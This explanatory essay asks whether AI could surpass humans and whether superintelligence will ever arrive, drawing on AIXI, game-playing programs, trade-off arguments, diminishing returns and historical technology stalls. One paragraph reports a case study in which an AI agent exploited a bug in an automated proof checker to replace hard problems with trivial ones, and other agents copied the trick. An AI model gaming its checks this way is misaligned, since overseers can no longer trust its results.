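More computation is useful only if it makes a system more capable, and physics does not say how capable a system could become. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now at Google DeepMind, approached this mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent takes actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards, which can never add up to more than 1. The agent's score is

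Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer program could describe. *V* is the total reward the agent *π* can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

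The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. As observations come in, it updates the probability of each hypothesis. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No other agent can achieve a higher average reward under these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. Hutter also proved that AIXI's performance converges on the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve such convergence.

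Code-breaking shows how far this ideal is from anything practical. Because AIXI has unlimited calculation, it could in effect try every possible key and, with enough intercepted messages, find the one that makes sense of them. A human code-breaker can't do that, and neither can any real computer if the key is long enough.

No computer can run AIXI. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem, the proven impossibility of a general method for telling whether a program will ever finish. Without such a method, no computer can always find the shortest program that describes an environment. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but Genewein and colleagues report that the simplest versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute to improve steadily. The theory therefore proves that the scale has a top and that every practical system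 falls short of it, but does not show how close an affordable machine could get.

It also doesn't show where people are on the scale. Legg and Hutter write that it is hard to know how well a human would do in complex environments, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. These are good reasons not to treat the score as a measurement of real systems, whether or not intelligence is a single scale. They are weaker objections to the more modest claim that an ideal agent would far outperform people, since AIXI's advantage in code-breaking does not depend on the exact weights.

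### Chess and Go

Games are evidence of what affordable machines can do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for about two decades no human has been able to compete with the best chess programs. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human examples by playing about five million games against itself. People had studied both games intensively for centuries, but their best play was still far below what was possible.

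These programs also show that a system can far surpass people without approaching perfection. Perfect play in chess or Go would require searching more positions than even a very advanced computer could examine. Strong programs search only a tiny fraction of them, using heuristics or learned judgement to choose which. So the fact that an ideal agent would need an infeasible amount of computation is a weak argument against the possibility of a superhuman one.

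But games suit machines unusually well. The rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and a computer can easily play millions of them. Diplomacy and medical research offer none of these advantages. The room for improvement also varies from game to game. Legg and Hutter describe one in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is right half the time, and no amount of intelligence can do better.

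A superhuman skill can also be very narrow. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. By their measure, Deep Blue is less intelligent than a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because that program can learn a little about almost anything.

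### Millions of human-level machines

Genewein and colleagues think that even if no single AI system ever got past the human level, groups of human-level systems would probably still surpass us and amount to general superintelligence, because software has advantages that brains lack. Developers can copy a program exactly, along with everything it has learned. They can run it faster on better hardware, pause it, or move it to another computer. A program can read several books in seconds, and identical copies can share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that learning makes to their weights.

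Running a trained system also usually takes far less compute than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ operations to train and needs about 10¹⁰ to classify a picture. The hardware that trained the first human-level system could therefore probably run a great many copies of it afterwards, even if compute stopped growing.

The test compares them with large groups of experts who have ten years and 2010 technology. In that time, a group of 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years of work. A million copies of an expert-level AI, each working at ten times human speed, would do the same amount in about 11 days. The test allows them roughly a year, so they would still finish in time if bad organisation wasted 97% of their effort.

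This calculation assumes that the work requires only thinking. If two of the ten years were spent waiting for cells to grow or for patients to respond to a drug, neither adding copies nor running them faster would shorten the wait, and the copies would miss the target. Mathematics and much of programming involve little such waiting, so faster copies help there even when one step has to follow another.

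The calculation also assumes that the copies are as good as experts. Human-level AI only has to match the median person, and a million ordinary people might never find a proof that one great mathematician would. More attempts can make up for less talent only if each attempt has some chance of success and someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. If each attempt at a proof has a one in 10,000 chance of working, 100,000 independent attempts will almost certainly produce at least one valid proof, which a proof checker can identify.

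A large group of AI copies would also have to coordinate its work. A million workers form about 500 billion pairs, far too many for everyone to talk to everyone else. Human organisations handle this with layers of management, but information gets lost between the layers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could communicate with every worker directly and would need fewer layers. Even so, reading a million reports uses compute, and some system has to settle the disagreements between them. They accept that, with fixed resources, this overhead eventually grows as a group gets larger. But large human organisations have such overhead too, and the copies only have to do better than those organisations. For work that is mostly thinking, a permanent plateau at the human level therefore looks unlikely if developers can afford enough expert-level copies. Superintelligence requires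 passing that level in nearly every field, including those that depend on slow experiments.

A more serious difficulty is that the copies are all alike. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will almost always be right. If they all reason in exactly the same way, they will all give the same answer, and the majority will be no more reliable than one person. Human groups also gain from specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues say that groups of AI agents today often gain from dividing up the work rather than from real specialisation, and they consider it an open question how much near-identical systems can gain from working together.

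Fast sharing can spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, who had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to others. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Developers could make copies more varied by training them on different material or giving them different experiences. But this would make it harder for the copies to share what they learn, because averaging the changes to their weights works best when the copies are nearly the same.

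## Whether more intelligence keeps paying off

Intelligence above the human level matters only if machines can reach it and gain something from it. Some critics deny that "more intelligent than humans" describes a single scale along which a machine could keep improving. Another concern is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, because many problems can't be solved by more thinking.

### One scale or many

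In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, different in every species, rather than a single quantity like loudness. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind, many of them better than people at something but none better at everything. Similarly, he points out, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

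In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully that any overall score depends on how much weight each task gets, and that no choice of weights is the right one. Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in reading facial expressions, while a person scores 50 in both. With equal weights, the machine wins 55 to 50. If facial expressions count for three quarters of the total, the person wins 50 to 37.5.

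But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. A machine that scored 90 and 80 would beat the same person however the scores were weighted. Definitions of superintelligence require this kind of lead at virtually all tasks. Without a scale, it is hard to tell how close a lopsided system is to superintelligence, but a system can still get ahead at nearly everything. Kelly's comparison with physical machines is also weaker for software, because one computer can run a chess program and then a translator, while a crane can't turn into a razor.

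The remaining part of Kelly's objection is a prediction that AI will stay lopsided. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think this is likely. They expect "strange intelligence", which is superhuman in some areas, worse than human in others, and prone to errors that few people would make.

Models have different strengths, but their test scores have mostly risen together, which is some evidence that getting better at one task doesn't usually mean getting worse at another. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, whereas a trade-off between tasks would tend to produce negative correlations. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, although several factors predicted the scores better than one did. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that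 a general factor's share of the variation fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, but the lower figure is based on only four models.

This shows that a growing budget can outweigh any trade-offs, at least so far, but trade-offs may still exist. Developers have given each generation more compute and more varied training, which could hide a trade-off that exists at any fixed budget.

### Brains, bodies and culture

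François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its limbs. He also pointed to feral children, who fail to acquire language after they return to civilisation. He thought most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, so a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today. He reasoned that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the major open problems.

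Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He notes that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so the achievements of the cleverest humans are weak evidence about a machine with advantages of that size. His main counterexample is Go, where human skill was also stored in a culture of teachers and recorded games. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that skill after three days of playing against itself.

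Go is an easy case for machines. But Chollet's point about culture is less of an obstacle than it seems, since developers can train a machine on much of what a culture has written down. The machine would still need experiments, as people do, to learn what nobody has found out yet.

### No free lunch

In a 2017 essay, later republished in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that trade-offs make superintelligence impossible. He compared it to an imaginary organism that is fitter in every environment than anything now living there. The organism would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such an organism, because a change that helps in one environment usually does harm in another.

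He calls this a "No Free Lunch principle", after a family of mathematical theorems. David Wolpert, who proved the first of them, summarises them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) as showing that every method of learning or searching performs equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems.

If every possible history of the world were equally likely, no method could use the past to predict the future. Suppose a lamp was on yesterday and the day before, and a learner has to predict whether it will be on today. The lamp has eight possible three-day histories, and two of them fit what the learner has seen: on-on-on and on-on-off. Those two are equally likely, so no method can beat a coin toss. The same would be true if the lamp had been on for a thousand days.

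*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives the exact condition for all search methods to do equally well, which is that a problem must be exactly as likely as any reshuffled version of it. For someone looking for the highest point on a map, this would mean that a real landscape was no more likely than one with the same heights scattered at random. The real world doesn't meet this condition. Real hills have slopes, so walking uphill is a sensible way to find the top.

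Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same point about data. Almost all possible strings of zeros and ones are patternless, so fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits, but real data usually compress well. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned from them, which suggests that very different kinds of real data share some structure.

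Wolpert cautions that observing the world is not uniform doesn't show which method suits it, because a method succeeds only as far as its assumptions match the problems it is used on. The theorems therefore leave open whether one system could excel at many real tasks.

Defenders of superintelligence often reply to Hoel that a system need only win on the tasks people care about. This is a good answer to the theorems, which cover all conceivable problems, but it would be circular as a proof that superintelligence is possible, because it assumes that one system can win on all of those tasks at once. Part of the evidence for that assumption is that people are better than chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks, including many that evolution never prepared us for. As Yudkowsky notes, people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't. We might have chosen tasks that favor us in that comparison,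 but the same bias would make it harder for a machine to beat us, since it would also be judged on tasks we chose.

Trade-offs between skills could still matter. Suppose a person has 20 units of ability to divide between two skills and puts 10 into each. A machine with 100 units could put 50 into each. It would be worse at one skill than a machine that put all 100 units there, but far better than the person at both. A reader's comment under Hoel's essay makes this point without the numbers, suggesting that there may be a boundary where every gain in one skill requires a loss in another, and that humans may be a long way from it.

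*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) is the newest version of the argument for specialized AI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't really general, and that an AI trained both to fold proteins and to fold laundry will probably lose to specialists at each. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, with realistic limits on those resources, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Yet they propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. They argue against building one all-purpose model, and a system that passed each task to the right specialist could satisfy both sides.

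Hoel has also partly changed his view. In a later note, he still calls true superintelligence impossible, but he accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks and expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Even a system that was better at everything might gain little from its extra ability. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares holds a nought, a cross or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw. Many children learn to play it perfectly, and a superintelligence would draw every game against them.

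Chess probably has a ceiling too, since most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw. But the ceiling is well above the best humans. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94 points per game.

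If there were no draws, this would mean winning 94% of single games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. A moderate advantage at each step can become an overwhelming one over many steps, so low returns on a single decision don't imply low returns overall.

### Chaos

The weather is chaotic, so small errors in the initial measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If errors doubled every day, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by only 3.3 days, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Measurements a million times as accurate would extend it by 20 days.

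Each improvement in measurement may extend weather forecasts by less than the last, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. If the first tenfold improvement added three days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach six days, however accurate the measurements became. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, find diminishing returns of this general kind in physics-based weather models.

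Nobody knows exactly how far ahead the weather can be forecast. The traditional limit is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate that reducing initial errors to a tenth of today's would allow useful forecasts to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. Vonich and Hakim also adjusted the initial conditions in an AI model, GraphCast, until its forecasts fitted the weather already recorded for 2020, and these forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

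The adjustments used the actual outcome, which no real forecaster knows in advance. They cut GraphCast's error at ten days by 86%, but the improvement in another AI model peaked at 21%, so much of the gain probably came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also find that AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, because their training data leave out small, fast processes. Such models may therefore make the weather look more predictable than it is.

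A superintelligence would face this limit too, and it might forecast the weather only a little further ahead than people can. It could still plan for several outcomes, or intervene. According to a paraphrase that Gwern quotes, von Neumann hoped to predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

### Problems that grow exponentially

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers barely help. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and 60 cities allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods are much better than checking every trip, but with a classic one the work still roughly doubles for each extra city. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time, because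 2²⁰ is about a million.

Gwern argues that these figures don't show that a superintelligence could plan routes hardly better than we can, because they describe the time a method needs to guarantee a perfect answer in the worst case. In practice, people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. On a 10,000-kilometre journey, that would add five kilometres at most.

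Most practical problems don't require a provably optimal solution. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need to prove that its routes are the best possible, and its problems usually have structure that a good method can exploit. Gwern adds that the last few percent can be valuable, because a shipping company that saved 1–2% on its largest cost could gain a major advantage over its rivals.

Approximation fails when an almost correct answer is worthless. For example, a cipher key with one wrong digit usually reveals nothing. If a cipher has no weakness and its key is 256 bits long, a computer has to search up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities (about 10⁷⁷), and no increase in speed will make that practical. But an attacker can often avoid the search. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency stole keys, intercepted computers in the post and exploited faulty software. Hard problems like this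 one limit what a superintelligence could do directly, but they limit human experts at least as much.

### Waiting for experiments

Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back "thinkism". He argues that nobody can work out how cells age merely by reading everything written about them. Someone has to do experiments, and a cell's metabolism won't speed up just because the scientist thinks faster. Physicists 1,000 times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider.

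Intelligence affects how many experiments are necessary. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a parasite, each test takes a month, and compounds can be mixed without affecting one another. Testing them one at a time could take 85 years. A better plan is to test a mixture of half the compounds, keep whichever half must contain the right one, and repeat, which takes ten months. A still faster plan is to number the compounds in binary and make ten mixtures, one for each digit, each containing all the compounds with a 1 in that position. Testing all ten mixtures at once identifies the compound in a month, because the results give each digit of its number. But no plan that relies on these tests can take less than a month, however clever the planner is.

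Simulations can sometimes replace a test. As Kelly points out, a simulation runs faster than reality only by leaving something out, but what it leaves out may not matter. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the accuracy of AI weather forecasts partly to leaving out small, fast processes, whose errors would otherwise spread to the large ones. These models outperform the best physics-based ones on many measures with a tiny fraction of the computing power. They learned from about 40 years of observations, although one early estimate held that forecasting from data alone would require 10³⁰ years. Somebody still had to collect those observations, and there may be no such record for a new drug or an unfamiliar material. The same need for experiments can slow research on AI itself.

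### Which limits could prevent superintelligence

Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, and ceilings, chaos and hard problems limit people as well as machines. These limits would prevent superintelligence only if human experts were already close to the best possible performance in a large share of fields. Kelly asks why we couldn't already be at the maximum. If we were, science and engineering would have almost no room to improve, which is hard to believe while people keep improving on their own results.

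Trade-offs between abilities could also prevent superintelligence by keeping machines worse than people at some important tasks forever. These trade-offs would have to persist no matter how much compute developers added or how many specialist systems they combined. A single human brain already combines the abilities that matter to people, and neither Kelly nor Hoel identifies two of them that a machine could never combine.

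Slow experiments come closest to blocking superintelligence under a strict definition. They could keep a system from meeting Genewein and colleagues' time limit in much of medicine, even if it far outperformed people elsewhere. Whether it counted as a superintelligence would then depend on how many slow fields it could miss and still satisfy the definition's "virtually all".

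## When slower progress means never

Even if machines can far surpass people, Harris's claim that any progress is enough can fail in two ways. The gains may shrink too quickly to add up to superintelligence, or the work may take so long that something stops it first.

### Gains that shrink

Suppose superintelligence lies 25 points above today's best AI system on some scale of ability. Progress adds 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and each later gain is half the one before. The total gain is 15 points after two years and 17.5 after three, but it never reaches 20, so AI improves every year without ever becoming superintelligent.

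Gains can also shrink towards nothing and still add up to any amount. If yearly gains follow the harmonic series (10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on), their total passes 25 in the seventh year and 50 in the 83rd. The total takes 12,367 years to pass 100 and about 272 million to pass 200, but it eventually passes every number. Mathematicians say that the harmonic series diverges, while the halving series converges on 20.

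Both futures have a total of 15 after two years, and after three their totals are 17.5 and 18.3. With ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell them apart at that point. Only one of them ever reaches superintelligence, and it does so four years later.

Convergence isn't always fatal, because the limit may lie above the target. If the first gain is 10 and each later gain is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, the total approaches

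10 / (1 − *r*).

This is 20 when *r* is 0.5, 25 when it is 0.6, and 100 when it is 0.9. In the last case, the system passes 25 in its third year. So anyone who argues that diminishing returns will prevent superintelligence has to show how quickly the returns diminish and how far away the target is.

Chalmers considers a similar case, in which a 10% increase in intelligence allows only a 5% increase in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains would make the machines about 21% more intelligent than the system at the start. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to superintelligence. But he doubts that returns would fall like this, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs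 nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but a comparison between two people can't show what happens over a long sequence of machines, each of which has harder problems to solve than the last.

Doing the research faster would not raise the limit of the halving series. If every year's work took a day, the total would get close to 20 within weeks and stay below it. The harmonic series has no limit, so if research ran 1,000 times as fast, the total would pass 100 in about 12 years instead of 12,367.

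Chess shows how a harmonic series could arise. A graph from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows computer chess ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Each doubling of computing power therefore went with roughly the same gain in rating, although better programs contributed too. If computing power had instead grown by the same amount every year, the first doubling would have taken one year, the next two and the next four. The yearly gains in rating would then have shrunk roughly like the terms of the harmonic series. If computing power had approached a ceiling and the programs had stayed the same, the ratings would have approached a ceiling too.

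How steep the slowdown looks also depends on the scale. Chalmers points out that an argument for ever-growing intelligence can succeed on one measure and fail on a rescaled version of it. In the halving series, the remaining distance to 20 halves every year, so a scale that counted halvings would show steady progress forever, even though the system would never reach 25 on the original scale.

Test scores can't rise above 100%, so gains have to shrink near the top, but those small gains can be valuable. A system that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish a 1,000-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. At 99.99%, it will succeed about 90% of the time. So unless someone can say where superintelligence lies on a flattening curve, the flattening is weak evidence that it will never arrive.

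### Chances that add up

Nobody knows how the gains will shrink, so it is more realistic to treat the arrival of superintelligence as a matter of chance. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not already happened. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates.

If superintelligence has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. After five centuries it is about 1 in 24,000. Harris is right in this case, and he would still be right if the yearly chance were 0.1%, although the wait would be much longer.

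Now add a 0.2% chance each year of a permanent stop, such as a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers. Sooner or later either superintelligence or the stop will come. Since superintelligence is ten times as likely in any given year, the chance that the stop comes first is

0.2 / (2 + 0.2) ≈ 9%.

Here the rate of progress does matter. If slower research cut the yearly chance of arrival to 0.2% and the risk of a stop stayed the same, the chance of "never" would rise to 50%. A further tenfold slowdown would raise it to 91%. At the same risk, progress that followed the harmonic series would almost certainly stop before reaching a distant target, because the chance of going 12,367 years without a permanent stop would be less than 1 in 50 billion.

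"Never" can be likely even if nothing stops the work. Suppose the hazard, or yearly chance of arrival, starts at 2% and declines smoothly, halving every decade, perhaps because researchers try their most promising ideas first. The total hazard over all future years is then 0.02 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.29, so the chance that superintelligence never arrives is *e*^(−0.29), or about 75%. If the hazard halved every 50 years instead, that chance would be about 24%.

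The table gives the chance that superintelligence has still not arrived:

| Yearly chance of arrival | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 82% | 13% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Constant 2%, with a 0.2% chance of a permanent stop | 82% | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| 2% at first, halving every decade | 87% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after ten years, but in the long run "never" is impossible in some and likely in others. Someone could forecast the next decade accurately and still be badly wrong about "never", because it depends on how the hazards change over centuries.

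"Never" and "not for an extremely long time" can also be hard to distinguish in practice. If the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving were 2% in the first year, 2%/2 in the second, 2%/3 in the third, and so on, it would be certain to arrive eventually, because these chances, like the harmonic series, add up without limit. But there would still be about a 75% chance that it had not arrived after a million years.

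Using a constant hazard also means assuming that people learn nothing from waiting. But they don't know the hazard, and a long wait would be evidence that it is low. Someone who starts with even odds between a yearly chance of 2% and a yearly chance of zero should, after a century without superintelligence, be about 88% confident that it is zero. Waiting can't refute Harris's prediction, but it can make it much less likely.

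### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version of the view that technology eventually reaches its goals, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

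Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Similarly, better instruments and discoveries elsewhere may make an unfunded field easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

The comparison works only if there is enough sand. People who pour 10 litres in the first year and halve the amount each year after that never stop pouring, but they will never fill a 25-litre box. The condition that efforts don't "effectively" cease therefore has to rule out this kind of dwindling, as well as wars, lasting bans and a loss of interest. It also has to hold for as long as the work takes. Like the argument from Chalmers, the conjecture leaves open whether its condition will hold. The 9% in the second row of the table comes entirely from cases in which the condition fails.

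Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture itself could be false. A technology could be physically possible but too difficult for people to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued.

Ordinary difficulty only delays progress, because people can eventually work through many hard steps if each one is feasible. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible at all or only that it will come soon, and whether they would still doubt it over 200 or 10,000 years. He argues that difficulty could cause a permanent plateau only if the goal required enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or from separately testable parts.

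Neural networks don't fit this description well. Training is a form of trial and error, and a network usually still works if a few of its weights are slightly wrong. Developers can also release a flawed system, study its mistakes and train a better one. A superintelligence might still need something that no sequence of feasible improvements leads to, but nobody has identified such a barrier. To prevent superintelligence permanently, a barrier would have to block every route to it, including brain emulation.

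Even if the conjecture is true, superintelligence might never arrive. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. People could learn how to build a superintelligence and decide not to build one.

### The AI winters

AI research has been through slumps before, known as AI winters. People usually date the first from 1974 to 1980 and blame it on broken promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had written in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a highly critical report for the body that funded British science, and support for AI in Britain collapsed. The same year, the US Congress barred the military research agency ARPA, until then the field's most generous sponsor, from funding work without a direct military purpose.

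In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes that this was a winter at all. The main association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the histories, while AI spread to many other universities. The membership figures are good evidence that the field didn't collapse, but weaker evidence about progress, since a growing number of people can work on programs that hardly improve.

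Haigh accepts that there was a real winter from the late 1980s. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that the boom before it rested on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected in interviews with human specialists. The most famous, XCON, checked customers' orders for the computer manufacturer DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 the company needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that. They had bought the software to replace experts but had to hire new ones to maintain it. The US military also lost patience, and at the end of 1987 it abandoned its main project to build a self-driving land vehicle.

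The slump lasted about two decades. It mainly affected funding and reputation. Machines kept getting better at some things, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the middle of this period. Neural networks revived the field in the 2010s, after mainstream AI had dismissed them. One leading textbook of 1983 gave them only two sentences, both dismissive. Researchers had kept developing them since the 1980s under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and they became practical once fast chips designed for video games and huge collections of internet data were available. This is the indirect route that Bostrom describes.

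Expert systems never recovered in the same way. Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge as rules, now has 30 million of them but has not achieved its founder's vision. Its history may resemble a convergent series, in which each new rule adds something but the total stays far below the goal. If so, AI got past that limit because another method had a higher one.

*Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that the winter may have helped, because a loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. A future bust might do more harm. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the expert-systems boom with the present one in language models and notes that a bust affects research funding as well as commercial investment. Researchers could then lose funding for alternatives just when the main method had failed. However, neural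 networks survived the last winter on modest budgets, and cheap research can continue through a long slump.

### Airliners, processors and fusion

Other technologies have stalled for different reasons. The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It burned a lot of fuel for about 100 seats, and its sonic boom was so loud that few countries wanted it flying overhead. The United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound in the 23 years since Concorde retired, but this stall could still end. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft past the speed of sound in January 2025, and that June the president ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban.

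The record for the fastest aircraft has a similar history. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how engineers improved each type of engine until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better type. The record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type. In both cases people could have gone on but lacked the incentive.

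Processor clock speeds stalled around 2005 because faster chips would have overheated. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, had roughly doubled every two years during the 1990s, and the fastest desktop processors reached 3.8 billion cycles a second by late 2004. Each generation of smaller transistors had been able to run at a lower voltage, which kept the heat under control, but designers could no longer lower the voltage much without letting too much current leak. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 billion cycles a second. If the earlier doubling had continued, they would have passed 3,000 billion by 2024.

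Chipmakers got round the problem by making chips do more calculations at once. They put several processors on a chip, and specialised chips now carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. This suits neural networks, because most of the work in training one is multiplications that don't depend on each other. Clock speeds never returned to their old rate of growth, and on silicon they probably never will, but customers kept getting the extra computation they wanted.

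Fusion power has a longer record of missed forecasts. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion, the process that powers the Sun, within two decades. Experiments improved rapidly until 1997, when JET, a reactor in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. JET's record for the energy released in one experiment then stood until JET broke it in 2021. The main obstacle was the need for a much larger machine. Governments agreed in 2006 to build one, called ITER, in France, and it is still under construction.

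In 2022 scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California used a different method, firing lasers at a pellet of fuel. They released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion research is therefore progressing again, partly through this method, but no power station runs on fusion yet. Of these cases, fusion comes closest to what a slow path to superintelligence might look like, with real gains over 70 years but the goal not yet reached.

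### How far to trust five cases

The second AI winter ended, and chipmakers found a way around the limit on clock speeds. Fusion research is moving again but has not reached its goal, supersonic passenger flights have not resumed, and the AI winter of the 1970s may not have been a stall. Even if progress had resumed in all five cases, they would be weak evidence that stalls are temporary. If 45% of all stalls were permanent, a random sample of five would still contain no permanent ones about 5% of the time.

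These five are also not a random sample, because they are famous, and people remember a stall partly because of what happened next. Starting from technologies that disappeared might make recovery look less likely, while counting every brief pause in a successful industry would make it look more likely. All five stalls also began within living memory, so none could have shown that a stall lasts for centuries.

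A general rule for how long trends last doesn't solve this problem. For a process that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, under which we should expect the process to continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years. Under the distribution he uses, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within *t* more years is *t* / (7 + *t*), or 22% for two years. The same formula gives the 23-year-old gap in supersonic passenger flight a 19% chance of lasting at least another century. But it gives anything a zero chance of lasting forever. Using the rule therefore means assuming that every stall ends, so it can't be evidence that a stall in AI would end.

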